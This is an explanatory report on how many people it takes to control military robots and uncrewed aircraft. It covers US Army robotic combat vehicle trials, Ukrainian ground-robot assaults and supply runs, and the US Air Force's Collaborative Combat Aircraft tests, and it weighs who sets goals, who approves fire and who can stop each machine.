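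This is good evidence that such a team can work together without overloading its members, but much weaker evidence of how many soldiers a robot needs, because 13 people shared the work of two ground robots and the aircraft. To find the minimum, researchers would have to repeat the missions with fewer soldiers until performance fell. Workload may also have stayed stable because the soldiers became more practised as the missions became harder. The soldiers rated their own workload, and Cheng's experiment with controllers gives some reason to check such ratings against performance.

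A simulator can repeat a battle safely and give every team the same enemy, which no field exercise can do, but it includes only the dust, delay and breakdowns that its programmers put in. In the field, a robot can throw a track in an unmapped ditch, and someone has to decide whether to go out and fix it. Soldiers in a simulator also know that a bad decision will not kill anyone, which probably affects how readily they leave a robot to itself. A second Army Research Laboratory study, on robots that scout and screen ahead of a force, listed trust, communications, shared understanding and mental workload as subjects for further research, all of which had already caused trouble in the field trials.

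### Fewer soldiers per robot

Recent field demonstrations have used far fewer soldiers per robot. El Español's *EEUU ensaya el blindado del futuro* (2026) reports on trials with FireAnt, a four-wheeled robot weighing about 27 kilograms that can scout, relay radio signals, jam or carry an explosive charge. A Bradley fighting vehicle carried five of them in one exercise, and in an earlier trial a squad-sized unit operated ten. FireAnt's maker says the robots coordinate with one another while people direct the group.

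In mid-October 2026 DARPA sent four larger ground vehicles across rolling terrain at Fort Knox, Kentucky. According to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon tests pack hunting with autonomous war robots*, an operator received a tip about a simulated enemy and sent the group to investigate. One vehicle scouted ahead, others moved up to support it, and one fired a simulated rocket at a target about 300 yards away. The vehicles moved and detected targets by themselves, but a person had to approve each shot.

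| Trial or plan | People | Robots | People per robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fort Carson, 2020 | 12 | 4 | 3 |
| RCV plan, early 2024 | 10 | 4 | 2.5 |
| RCV platoon after July 2024, at five soldiers per vehicle | 15 | 4 | 3.75 |
| FireAnt trial, assuming a nine-soldier squad | 9 | 10 | 0.9 |
| DARPA at Fort Knox, 2026 | 1 | 4 | 0.25 |
| OFFSET | 1 | about 100 | 0.01 |

The rows are based on different counts. The RCV figures include drivers of the control vehicles, while the last two include only the person giving orders, though technicians also attended the Fort Knox demonstration. But the difference is too large to be explained by counting alone. Nobody drove the robots at Fort Knox, which removed the main reason for the RCV's large crews. DARPA planned further tests with serving soldiers for December, which should allow a better comparison.

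Once the robots drive themselves, the time needed to approve shots may limit how many robots one soldier can control. If each robot finds a possible target every two minutes and a person needs 30 seconds to look at it and decide, the fan-out is 120 ÷ 30 + 1 = 5. In a heavy fight, with each robot finding a new target every 15 seconds, it falls to 1.5, the same as for driving over rough ground. Commanders would then have to choose between adding people, accepting slower fire and examining each target less carefully, as headquarters did with lists of targets.

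### From operating to commanding

Dave Rowland, a retired Army colonel, and Brian Hester, a retired command sergeant major, think the Army has to move beyond one soldier controlling one machine. In a September 2026 article for West Point's Modern War Institute, summarised by Military Times, they describe a progression in which a soldier first operates one system, then supervises several, then coordinates teams of crewed and uncrewed vehicles, and eventually commands autonomous formations through mission command. They argue that autonomy will matter when a brigade has enough machines doing enough jobs to change how it fights, and that a brigade cannot reach that point if a soldier must continuously control each machine.

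Suppose a brigade of 4,000 soldiers receives 200 robots. If each robot needs 3.75 soldiers, the robots would occupy 750 people, almost a fifth of the brigade. If each operator controls four robots, a fan-out of 4, the brigade would need 50 operators.

Each step in the progression is harder than the number of robots alone would suggest. Supervising several robots requires neglect times much longer than interaction times on the terrain where the brigade will fight. Coordinating them with crewed vehicles brings back the radio traffic that led the 2024 platoon to add a third control vehicle. Commanding a formation through mission command requires machines that can act on a commander's intent when nobody can reach them, and Hepworth and colleagues doubted that machines could do this in complicated situations. Rowland and Hester acknowledge that most Ukrainian ground robots are still remotely driven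 or have only limited autonomy. They want brigades to train at home with large numbers of robots now, so that soldiers find the failures before the technology is finished. That seems right, since the 2024 platoon discovered that it needed the third control vehicle only by operating in the field without it.

The Army is reorganising around this goal. On 1 October 2026, Acting Army Secretary Adam Telle signed a memo directing the vice chief of staff to set up the Futures and Autonomous Systems Command, or FASCOM (Scanlon, 2026, *US Army to stand up command for unmanned and autonomous warfare*). The Army created FASCOM by renaming its Futures and Concepts Command, which it had activated only that February. Some of the Army's first robotics technicians, who graduated that month, will join the experimental units that FASCOM supports (Lawrence, 2026, *Three-star will head Army's new autonomy command*).

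In FASCOM's first projects, several large formations each work on a different problem. Defense Daily's *LaNeve Redesignates Army’s FCC To Be New Futures and Autonomous Systems Command* lists an autonomous artillery or missile battery and a watercraft company for I Corps, an armoured reconnaissance company for III Corps, and an obstacle-breaching company for V Corps. The reconnaissance company is closest to the RCV's old job. Telle's memo also makes autonomous combat vehicles a priority for fielding by fiscal year 2028, which ends in September 2028.

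Specialist technicians and permanent units should help with faults that a platoon on a short trial cannot fix. But calling a unit an "autonomous company" does not determine how many soldiers it needs. For each trial, the Army could publish how long the robots ran without help, how long each intervention took and what kind of ground they were on. Commanders could then estimate the number of soldiers needed before the company went to war.

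### The five questions

1. **Who sets the goal?** The platoon's leaders do, under orders from their company commander. The Army made a wider choice in advance by giving the robots the job of meeting the enemy first.

2. **Who chooses the action or target?** In the RCV trials the operator chose the route and the gunner chose the target. At Fort Knox the software chose the movements and proposed the targets, and a person approved each shot.

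3. **Who carries it out?** The robot moves and fires, but at Fort Carson soldiers did much of the work through it by remote control, even where software could have driven.

4. **Who can stop it?** The operator can, but only after the delay in the picture, the time to react and the delay in the command. Software on board can brake sooner. A person who supervises several robots can stop only the one they are looking at, unless the controls include a single order that halts them all.

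5. **What happens when communication fails?** A remotely driven RCV loses its driver and gunner together. Lieutenant General Robert Rasch, whose office bought the early systems, told Breaking Defense that the Army did not want a robot "wandering off the battlefield" or an enemy taking one over. A robot that halts cannot wander, but an enemy can capture it, weapon included. The platoon may then send soldiers forward to recover it, and they would be making the first contact that the robot was supposed to spare them.

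## Remotely driven ground robots in Ukraine

Ukraine had less choice than the U.S. Army, which could cancel the RCV and start again. Ukrainian soldiers could no longer move safely near the front, because the enemy can see and hit almost anything that moves within 20 km of the line, according to RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026). Ukraine is also short of soldiers. Livingstone (2026), in *‘We don’t have infantry’*, reported that front-line units often had 50–60% of their authorised strength, and that in some sectors no more than 12 soldiers held 5 to 10 km of front.

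A typical Ukrainian ground robot is a wheeled or tracked cart that a soldier drives by remote control from a shelter. According to TechRadar's *'UGVs are the new future of warfare'*, the average robot costs about $30,000. Supply robots carry 200 to 600 kg, while an infantryman can carry about 20 kg over any significant distance.

### From supply runs to assaults

Ukrainian units first used ground robots to deliver food and ammunition and evacuate the wounded. In *Ukraine's robot army will be crucial in 2026*, an article for the Atlantic Council, a Washington research institute, Kirichenko (2026) says these experiments began after aerial drones had come to dominate the battlefield in late 2023.

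The first assault by drones and ground robots alone took place near Lyptsi, north of Kharkiv, in December 2024. The Counteroffensive's *Inside Ukraine's historic first all-drone assault on Russian positions* (2025) reports that the commander of the Khartiia Brigade gave his units a week to organise it, and that senior officers half expected the Russians to wipe out the force early on. The units rehearsed three times and moved the machines to their starting points 48 hours ahead. Fewer than 100 people launched about 30 machines. Some were ground robots with explosives or machine guns, and others were FPV drones, small aircraft that a pilot steers using an onboard camera, usually into the target. Each machine had its own operator. Including planners and support staff, the attack used up to three people per machine, about the same as the U.S. Army's trial at Fort Carson.

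The planners worried more about craters and trenches than infantry would have. In UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s First Robot-Only Assault*, a staff officer says that these can trap a ground robot, so his team mapped exact routes from aerial photographs and updated the maps almost daily, since one rainstorm could change the terrain. Even so, one robot got stuck and another bogged down on its way back. The brigade says Russian fire and jamming destroyed no robots. The assault took one or two hours, and infantry then secured the position. Almost everything known about the attack comes from the brigade. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, December 20, 2024* (2024) also relied on the brigade's spokesperson, who gave neither the date nor the positions.

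In July 2025 the 3rd Separate Assault Brigade announced that its robot crews had taken prisoners. Infantry attacks in the area around a fortified dugout in Kharkiv region had failed twice, with losses, according to dev.ua's *The world's first robotic assault*. The brigade's NC13 unit hit the entrance with an FPV drone and a ground robot loaded with anti-tank mines. Euromaidan Press' *First battlefield capitulation to robots* quotes an operator saying the dugout survived and the crew was ordered to hit it again. As another robot approached, two Russian soldiers held up a cardboard sign saying they wanted to surrender. The operators withheld the second blast and used a small reconnaissance drone to lead the men to Ukrainian lines. Infantry occupied the area in 15 to 20 minutes.

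Late in 2025 the Third Army Corps, to which the brigade belongs, said that a single robot with a machine gun had held a position for 45 days. Kirichenko reports that it received maintenance and fresh ammunition every 48 hours, which makes about 22 services. BGR's *Ukrainian Troops Are Getting Tons Of War Robots* (2026) identifies it as a Droid TW 12.7, which a soldier operates with a tablet, and says that it responded to requests from command and observation posts. Neither account explains where the servicing took place. Either mechanics had to cross the most dangerous ground each time, or the robot drove back to them and left the position empty while they worked. Both arrangements are much safer than keeping soldiers in a trench for six weeks.

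President Volodymyr Zelensky said in *Every New Ukrainian Development Shortens the Distance to Peace* (2026), an address on 13 April, that Ukraine had taken an enemy position "exclusively by unmanned platforms" for the first time in the war. He gave no place or date, and sources disagree about which operation he meant. The 3rd Assault Brigade says it was the 2025 capture, and The Independent's *Russian soldiers surrendered to Ukrainian assault using only unmanned robots, says Zelensky* (2026) gives the same account. RAND treated the event as new. The Ukrainian analyst Ivan Stupak guessed in The Moscow Times' *Zelensky Says Kyiv Seized a Russian Position With Drones and Robots* (2026) that the position was small and secondary.

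Zelensky seems most likely to have meant the 2025 capture, because he mentioned a surrender and no Ukrainian losses, though the brigade has an interest in claiming the credit. If so, the "first" happened nine months before he announced it, and infantry had arrived within minutes.

### The scale of robot use

The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (2026) gives the Defence Ministry's count as 7,511 missions in January 2026 and 31,398 in October, or about 1,000 a day. The vast majority were simple supply runs rather than assaults. Monthly growth slowed from 26% in August to 13% in September and 10% in October, according to figures in 24tv.ua's *Українські військові встановили рекорд із застосування НРК* (2026).

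Ukraine's Defence Ministry ordered 25,000 ground robots in the first half of 2026, more than double the total for 2025, and Defence Minister Mykhailo Fedorov wants robots to handle all front-line logistics, according to Defense News' *Ukraine ramps up ground robot production to spare soldiers, haul ammo* (2026). Kirichenko cites a BBC report from November 2025 that robots were delivering up to 90% of supplies to positions around Pokrovsk. But robots carry out no more than 0.3% of medical evacuations, according to UA.News' *Ukraine Conducts First Combat Mission Using an AI-Powered Ground Robot* (2026).

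The mission counts cover only successful missions, so they leave out robots that never arrived. Units log each success in Delta, the military's shared digital map, and earn points that buy equipment, which gives them good reason to report every one. TechRadar puts losses at 10–15% of deployed robots, though mechanics later repair many of them. Repairs are harder because Ukraine has about 550 models from 270 manufacturers, with different motors, bolts and power connectors.

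Claims about lives saved need more care. Zelensky counted one life saved for each of 22,000 missions. NC13 claims 6,000 lives saved, and its commander, Mykola Zinkevych, explains the method in Tucha (2026), *How "Makar" is building the NC13 ground strike drone unit*. Destroying a dugout and its defenders would take up to eight soldiers, and the unit sends two explosive robots instead. This method counts soldiers who did not have to go, many of whom would have survived. If, hypothetically, one in twenty would have died, replacing 6,000 soldiers would have saved 300 lives.

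NC13 also reported more than 60 assaults and special operations in nine months, plus 103 missions behind Russian lines. Over roughly the same period, the ministry counted about 140,000 robot missions. Other units also attack with robots, but assaults are a very small part of the total.

### Operation Vivaldi and the 28 robots

In September 2026 the Third Army Corps revealed that it was conducting an offensive, Operation Vivaldi, near Lyman in northern Donetsk region. Defence24's *28 robots for an assault?* (2026) reports that the operation ended on 14 October and, according to the corps commander, Brigadier General Andrii Biletskyi, regained 277 square kilometres. Biletskyi said that drones and ground robots always went ahead of the infantry. In one sector the corps cleared mines from 30 km of routes. Robots cleared an especially difficult section in two nights. *3rd Army Corps was first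 in world to use remote-controlled demining vehicles* reports the corps's estimate that two companies of sappers would have needed a week.

Most robots in Vivaldi were probably carrying supplies. RealClearDefense's *Can Robots Bring Maneuver Warfare Back?* (2026) reports roughly 15,700 missions and 3,300 tons of cargo, an average of around 210 kg per mission if every robot carried a load.

Some of NC13's robots carried two disposable grenade launchers, which operators fired at Russian positions before driving the robots inside and detonating them. Heavy bomber drones set others down more than 10 km behind the Russian line, where they could lie in ambush for days. LB.ua's *Третій армійський корпус показав перше у світі десантування НРК у тил противника* (2026) reports that the Russians found and destroyed the first two, and that a second pair, sent the same day, hit a shelter where Russian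 troops gathered. Zinkevych estimates that about 80% of these operations succeed. He says that jammers and interceptors do not affect the robots, but the loss of the first pair shows that the Russians can find them on the ground.

Two weeks after Vivaldi ended, Russian forces reportedly stopped a much larger robot attack near Lyman. The details come from Russian sources summarised by Defence24. A Russian military channel counted 28 robots, of which 18 had two anti-tank launchers each, two had automatic grenade launchers, and eight carried explosive charges. Russian reconnaissance spotted them, and FPV and bomb-dropping drones repelled the attack. The Ukrainian command had not confirmed the action by 6 November, and it is unclear whether infantry or aerial drones were supporting the robots.

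Axe (2026) argues in *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers* that the defeat will not matter much, because Ukrainian factories are making so many robots that a later attack of the same size could succeed. More robots would help if they exhausted the defenders' drones or crews. But a Droid TW 12.7 travels at about 6 km/h, so it takes some 50 minutes to cross five kilometres, long enough for a drone crew to attack several times. The defence also costs less, since 28 robots at $30,000 each cost $840,000, while 100 FPV drones at an illustrative $500 each cost $50,000. Ukraine may still accept that exchange if the alternative is to send soldiers, but it would need another way past the drones to gain ground.

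### Who does what in an assault

An attack like the one in July 2025 divides the work among people who may be many kilometres apart.

| Person | Task | Main decision |
|---|---|---|
| Drone observer | Films the position from above and shares the video | Where to look |
| Driver | Steers one ground robot by its camera | Route and speed |
| Gunner | Aims and fires a weapon on a robot | When to fire, within orders |
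| Commander | Follows the video and directs the crews | Whether to strike again or stop |
| Infantry | Enter the position, search it and hold it | How to deal with whatever is inside |

One soldier may both drive and shoot, and a robot that carries only explosives needs no gunner. The observer has more influence than the job title suggests, because a ground robot's camera sits low and grass or a bank of earth can block the driver's view. A driver who cannot see the dugout will turn when the observer says to. At Lyptsi, the operators sat in different places and followed a shared video feed, so an observer's error could have misled several of them at once.

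The order of events varies between attacks. Razomua.media reports that Ukraine's 33rd Separate Assault Regiment attacked two buildings in Donetsk region with two Droid robots, a bomber drone and an FPV drone. The robots went first and opened fire from up to a kilometre away. Zinkevych's unit usually relies on explosives, which require the driver to get the robot to the target.

Many more people support the crews. In February 2026 the Lava battalion, now a regiment, destroyed a Russian position in the city of Kupiansk without sending a soldier onto the battlefield. Militarnyi's *Lava Regiment Carried Out Fully Robotized Operation to Eliminate Russian Forces* quotes the unit's press service as saying that dozens of people supported the operation, including planners, scouts, engineers, mechanics and signallers.

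### Radio, satellite and cable

All of these people depend on a link to the robot, and Ukrainian crews use three kinds.

| Link | Advantage | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Radio | The robot can move freely within range | Jamming, hills, buildings or bad weather |
| Satellite, mainly Starlink | Works far beyond the range of a ground radio | A service outage, or trees and walls that block the dish's view of the sky |
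| Fibre-optic cable | An enemy cannot jam it | The cable runs out, or a blast, shrapnel or rough ground cuts it |

A ground robot's low antenna limits its radio range. On perfectly flat ground, the line of sight between an antenna one metre up and another on a ten-metre mast extends about 15 km, and a single low ridge can break the link at a much shorter distance. A drone can relay the signal from above, but the crew must then protect the drone too.

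Accounts differ on whether ground robots are harder to jam than aerial drones. Kirichenko writes that they are, but a sergeant who helped plan the Lyptsi assault told UNITED24 Media that jamming affects the two in similar ways, and that the longer answer was classified. The difference probably depends on how close the robot is to the jammer and which link it uses.

A robot's response to a lost connection should depend on the cause. A jammed robot can wait, or reverse along its own track to the last place where the radio worked. Neither will reconnect a robot whose cable has been cut. A satellite outage may affect every robot in the area, so a commander who planned for one robot to cover another could lose the use of both.

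Satellite links also let crews work from much farther away. TechRadar quotes Oleg Fedoryshyn of DevDroid, which makes the Droid, as saying that an operator can sit 50 km from the robot and hand over to a colleague at the end of a shift. UNIAN's *The world's first unmanned combat mission*, however, describes a soldier who directs robots from a basement less than 10 km from the front, well within range of Russian drones.

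### Where software has taken over

The links between operators and robots are the main reason Ukraine wants more autonomy. So far, software has taken over only parts of the work, and the most mature example is in the air.

An FPV drone often loses its signal just before it hits, because it drops behind trees or flies near a jammer. With automatic final-approach guidance, the pilot marks a target, and onboard software tracks it and steers the drone the rest of the way. A Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) report based on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian soldiers and manufacturers, summarised in The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* (2026), found that this guidance raised hit rates from 10–20% to 70–80%, so that one or two drones could do the work of eight or nine. One company sells a guidance module for $50 to $100.

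CSIS also reports that people decide on attacks and can override the software at any time. But they can override it only while the link works, and the guidance is most useful when the link has failed. Once the signal drops, the pilot who chose the target cannot turn the drone away in the last few seconds, even if a child runs toward the target.

Detection aids for gunners leave more control with the person. The Droid TW 12.7 has a thermal camera and two ordinary ones, and its software has two modes. One flags any movement, and the other looks for enemy soldiers. BGR puts its range at more than 600 metres. On a long watch over an empty field, a gunner would probably miss less with the movement mode, but would also get alarms for dogs and blowing branches. The soldier mode should give fewer false alarms, but it leaves more of the judgement to software.

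In *'Robots don't bleed'* (Kottasová, Tarasova-Markina and Butenko, 2026), Zinkevych said he would not let software fire because nobody can be sure that AI will tell friend from foe or that it will not malfunction. "The final decision must always be made by a human," he said. The two prisoners of 2025 illustrate his concern. Software could have correctly identified both men as Russian soldiers, but it would also have had to understand a cardboard sign to know that they were surrendering.

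The most recent change is in driving. In October 2026 the Lava regiment reported that an AI system had driven a supply robot along 93% of a 20 km route in combat conditions. *93% of route without operator*, an article on the Ukrainian site Censor.NET, describes the method. A separate robot first travelled the route and built a three-dimensional model of it using lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. The supply robot then followed the model, using its cameras to detect the road, its edges and any obstacles. The operator could adjust the route and set speeds, but drove for only 1.4 km. UA.News and UNIAN later reported that nobody intervened, but the regiment's figure is more credible.

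Andrii Kopach, who commands the regiment's ground robots, said that the operator "stops being a driver and becomes a dispatcher", and that the aim is for one dispatcher to handle several robots. If speed was constant and the other 18.6 km needed no attention, the fan-out formula would give about 14 robots per person. The real number will be much lower, because the dispatcher also watches for mines and FPV drones. One drive is too little evidence to show how often the software gets stuck.

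The method works only if a robot survives the first trip to make the map, and the ground may then change, as the planners at Lyptsi found when it rained. It is therefore better suited to a supply route that a unit uses many times, where one scan can serve twenty deliveries, than to an assault over ground that nobody has crossed. But repeated use of a route also shows the enemy where to lay mines.

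RAND wrote in April that ground robots' autonomy was mostly limited to tasks such as highlighting enemy positions and did not extend to driving. The Lava drive shows that software can now do much of the driving on a mapped road, but RAND's assessment still holds elsewhere.

### Whether robots replace infantry

There is a serious case that robots are replacing infantry. Livingstone writes that drones, ground robots, sensors and minefields have taken over from infantry in many places because the soldiers are not there. Biletskyi says that infantry now does only about 10% of what it did before drones became widespread. According to Mint's *Unmanned frontline* (2026), which draws on Reuters, his corps aims to replace about a third of its front-line troops with unmanned systems by the end of 2026.

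RAND expects robots to support infantry for the foreseeable future, mainly because soldiers can climb, jump and wade where wheels and tracks can't go, and because every remote link can fail. Kirichenko adds that when small groups of Russians slip into a town, soldiers have to clear the buildings and hold them. He cites Valerii Zaluzhnyi, Ukraine's former commander-in-chief, who says robots already reduce casualties but cannot yet replace people at scale. Robert Tollast, a land warfare expert at RUSI, compares ground robots without infantry to tanks without infantry.

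The operations mostly support the sceptics who doubt that robots can hold ground. Infantry moved in after the assault at Lyptsi, and did so within 20 minutes in a 2025 operation. The main exception is the 45-day position, a single case that the corps itself reported. Vivaldi also combined robots with infantry, artillery and electronic warfare. Ryan (2026), a retired Australian general who has long argued for ground robots, describes it as robots joining combined arms operations without wholly replacing them.

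But RAND was too cautious in saying that robots would support the fight rather than lead it. Five months later, robots went ahead of the infantry throughout Vivaldi. An infantry company can hold more ground with fewer people at risk if robots carry its water, clear its mines and make the first approach to a dugout, even if soldiers still have to occupy the dugout afterwards.

### Removing people from danger

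Ground robots can take soldiers out of danger without reducing the number Ukraine needs. In July 2025 Captain Oleksandr Yabchanka of the Da Vinci Wolves battalion said that a ground robot needs a crew, and that his side had so far reduced the risk but not the number of people, according to Verkkouutiset's *Näin taistelurobotit moukaroivat hyökkääjää*. If one armed robot replaces four soldiers in a trench, three people on eight-hour shifts must watch its cameras day and night, and a mechanic must keep it running. The army still needs four people, but they are now in a shelter. The work also suits an army whose average front-line soldier is in his mid-forties, because a man who can no longer run with 20 kg on his back may drive a robot very well.

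Driving ground robots remotely takes soldiers out of danger without necessarily reducing their control, and may increase it. A driver in a shelter is not being shot at, can hand over when tired, and can ask a commander who sees the same picture. An infantryman at the entrance to the dugout in 2025 might have thrown a second grenade before anyone could hold up a sign. However, a remote crew sees only what the cameras show. Elke Schwarz, who studies military technology at Queen Mary University of London, warns in TechRadar that operating weapons from a distance may also make armies readier to use force.

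Autonomy can remove a person from control without making anyone safer. An FPV pilot is equally far from the target whether the pilot or the software flies the last few hundred metres. Other people are in danger but have no control, such as a wounded soldier evacuated by robot, who depends on a driver he may not be able to contact. UNIAN reports that a platoon commander told the Associated Press that the wounded do not always agree to be evacuated this way.

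Removing people from the battlefield can also lead to removing them from control, because a remote operator needs a communications link, and each jammed radio or cut cable is a reason to give the machine more autonomy. Danylo Tsvok, who heads the Defence Ministry's AI centre, says the goal is effectiveness rather than 100% autonomy. That goal would still allow a good deal of autonomy if jamming gets worse.

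### The five questions

1. **Who sets the goal?** Commanders do. At Lyptsi the brigade commander also decided that only machines would attack, and the planners worked out what those machines could reach. The points that units earn for missions give them a further reason to undertake some tasks.

2. **Who chooses the action or target?** The crew and its commander choose from the video. Detection software can influence where a gunner looks, and on the Lava drive software chose the path within a route that people had approved. With final-approach guidance, the pilot marks the target and the software follows it.

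3. **Who carries it out?** The robot does, usually with one operator to each machine. Infantry then search and hold the position, which remains the most dangerous part of an assault that people do in person.

4. **Who can stop it?** The operator or commander can, as long as the link works. Two Russian soldiers survived in 2025 because the crew saw their sign and held the second blast. Nobody can recall an FPV drone that has lost its signal and is flying itself into the target.

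5. **What happens when communication fails?** A remotely driven robot stops being useful until the link returns, and the enemy may destroy or capture it. An armed robot that holds a position alone leaves a gap in the line, so its unit needs a drone or a squad that can cover it. A supply robot with a mapped route can keep going and deliver the load. A drone in its final approach also keeps going, so the pilot should choose only targets that will still be legitimate if nobody can look again.

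## Fighter pilots directing uncrewed aircraft

Unlike a Ukrainian soldier driving a supply robot, a fighter pilot is already flying one aircraft and can't give a second one full attention, so the second has to fly itself. The U.S. Air Force is buying uncrewed jets that work this way under its Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) programme. The pilot of a crewed fighter gives a tactical instruction, such as an area to patrol or an enemy to engage, and software on the uncrewed jet converts it into headings, speeds and turns.

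### The programme

CCAs are meant to carry extra sensors and missiles into airspace where the Air Force would rather not risk a pilot. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Air Force Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA)* (2025), officials estimated that each might cost about a third as much as a crewed fighter. In 2023 an official described a notional fleet of 1,000, assuming that two would fly with each of about 500 advanced fighters. *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A* (Stassis, 2026) puts the programme's budget request for fiscal year 2027 at $2.37 billion. Stassis later reported that by October 2026 the Air Force was aiming for 500 combat-ready aircraft by 2032 and 1,000 overall.

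The first two types are Anduril's YFQ-44A Fury and General Atomics' YFQ-42A. Both companies won production contracts in June 2026. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts* gives a nearer target of more than 150 aircraft by the end of the decade. The factories would then have to deliver about 350 more in roughly two years to reach 500 by 2032.

The Air Force buys the aircraft and the software that flies the mission separately. Six companies are eligible to sell the software, and three of them now have funding to compete. The Air Force plans to choose a main supplier by summer 2027. All six companies must follow a government-owned standard so that one company's software can run on another's jet. The Air Force will pay the full licence fee only if the software's users find that it meets their needs.

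This gives pilots some influence over the product, which Patriot's crews never had. It also means that an uncrewed jet may behave differently after a software change while looking the same. A pilot who has learned that one program turns early when it meets an enemy head-on will have to learn how the next one behaves.

### Dogfights against software

Much of the Air Force's confidence in such software comes from tests by DARPA. In the AlphaDogfight Trials, eight companies wrote programs to fly a simulated F-16 in a dogfight, a close-range fight in which each aircraft tries to get behind the other. DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020) reports that a small Maryland company, Heron Systems, beat the other seven and then beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0. Lockheed Martin's program, which came second, also won 5–0 against a graduate of the Air Force's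 F-16 weapons instructor course.

*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide et al., 2021) describes the Lockheed program and the rules of the trials. A program scored by keeping its opponent 500 to 3,000 feet away and inside a 2-degree cone in front of its own aircraft's nose. At 1,000 feet, that cone is about 35 feet across, less than the length of an F-16. Damage built up faster at closer range. A fight lasted at most five minutes, and an aircraft that dropped below an altitude of 1,000 feet lost.

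The Lockheed program used reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions, receives a numerical reward and gradually favours the actions that earn more. The engineers trained three separate sets of behaviour. One manoeuvred into a position behind the opponent from which the opponent could not escape. The other two focused on shooting, one aggressively and one cautiously. A fourth program chose among them ten times a second. Training one of the three took up to a month.

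The engineers also found that the same program could win on one type of computer chip and lose on another, because rounding differences of about a millionth, repeated 50 times per simulated second, grew until the aircraft flew a different path. They solved the problem by cutting the numbers to fewer decimal places. A certification test on one computer is therefore weak evidence of how such software will behave on another.

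Besides reacting faster, the software received the exact position, speed and attitude of both aircraft, while the human pilot had to find the opponent through a virtual-reality headset. Justin Mock, a weapons school graduate who co-hosted the final, called the software's aiming "superhuman" but said that nobody has such perfect information in real combat, according to Aviation Today (2020). The 5–0 score therefore reflects both better flying and better information.

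DARPA then moved the software into a real aircraft, the X-62A, a modified F-16. The project made 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023 (DefenseScoop, 2024). According to *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024), the teams began with defensive manoeuvres and went on to nose-to-nose attacks against a crewed F-16. The two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour, which would put them just over a second apart if that was their closing speed.

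Safety pilots aboard the X-62A could switch the AI off but never had to during the dogfights. That is encouraging, but 21 flights are few. Even if pilots had to switch the AI off on an average of one flight in 20, there would be about a one-in-three chance of it not happening in 21 flights. The flights show that the software could manoeuvre safely near another fighter, but Kohler's account gives no scores, so it is unclear whether the AI would have beaten the pilot. DARPA (2023) reported some differences from the simulations but no major problems.

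### Flights with a pilot in charge

The X-62A carried its human supervisors on board. Since 2025 the Air Force and its contractors have tested uncrewed jets that receive commands from outside the aircraft.

| Date | Uncrewed aircraft | Who gave the orders | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | MQ-20, an older drone used as a stand-in | F-22 pilot with a tablet | Flew under the pilot's direction |
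| February 2026 | MQ-20 | F-22 pilot | Followed waypoints, patrolled, engaged simulated enemies |
| April 2026 | YFQ-44A | Operational airmen | Flew practice sorties |
| July 2026 | YFQ-44A | Operator on the ground | Fired a missile at a digital target |
| October 2026 | YFQ-44A | F-22 pilot | Manoeuvred and carried out simulated combat tasks |
| November 2026 | YFQ-42A | Not stated | Fired a missile from its internal bay at a digital target |

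The U.S. Air Force's *Experimental Operations Unit accelerates Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* reports that a warfighter, rather than an engineer or test pilot, controlled every sortie in the April flights. That summer, crewed fighters flew beside both types of CCA but did not control them.

In early October an F-22 pilot took control of an uncrewed YFQ-44A in flight. D'Urso (2026), in *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time*, quotes the Air Force as saying that the pilot acted as an airborne "quarterback" and issued "high-level tactical directives to a single YFQ-44A". The test showed that software on an uncrewed fighter could carry out orders sent from another aircraft's cockpit. Stassis, reporting the announcement, mentions in-flight manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks but gives no details of them and does not name the software. Outsiders therefore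 cannot tell whether the pilot gave orders like "intercept that aircraft" or "turn to heading 270", which would be very different achievements.

In the July weapons test over the Mojave Desert, a human supervisor on the ground gave the order to fire, and Anduril's software did the rest, from seeking the target to computing an intercept course, according to New Atlas' *US Air Force makes its first wingman drone missile launch*. The article calls the AIM-120 air-to-air missile live, but an Air Force spokesperson told Stassis that it was inert. The target existed only as data, so the test showed that the jet could launch a missile on command, but not whether its sensors would find a real aircraft or tell an enemy from a friend.

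Airforce Technology's *YFQ-42 CCA launches AIM-120 from internal bay* reports that General Atomics' jet also launched a missile in November and that both types were due to join the Emerald Flag exercise in December. In the tests the Air Force has described, a fighter pilot directed a CCA through simulated combat and a ground operator ordered a launch. A harder test would have a fighter pilot order a launch from a CCA while flying and under pressure.

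### Why the air is easier than the ground

Software flew a fighter at close quarters in 2023, but in 2026 a supply robot still needed a scanned route and an operator's help to drive 20 km in Ukraine. Much of the difference comes from their surroundings. A jet at 30,000 feet may have nothing solid within several kilometres, whereas a ground robot has to judge every few seconds whether a dark patch ahead is a shadow, a puddle or a ditch.

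The physics is also more predictable in the air than on the ground. The AlphaDogfight programs, which controlled the F-16 through aileron, elevator, rudder and throttle, trained on a flight model that engineers consider very accurate. A program could therefore fight tens of thousands of practice battles and learn behaviour that would work in a real aircraft. A simulator for ground robots has to predict how a track will grip wet clay on a slope, and that grip changes from one metre to the next and after every shower.

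Height also helps with communication. Two aircraft at 10,000 metres can have a line of sight of more than 700 km, compared with about 15 km for a ground robot's antenna. No ridge blocks the signal between them, although an enemy can still jam it. A jet that develops a fault may also be able to fly back for repairs, while a ground robot that loses a track is stuck until someone recovers it.

Autonomy is harder in the air in one respect, because a ground robot that meets a situation it can't handle can stop and wait for help, while a jet must keep flying on limited fuel. Open sky makes movement easier but helps much less with judgement. In 2003, the Patriot air defence system's computer labelled two friendly jets in open sky as missiles.

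### Why the pilot still leads

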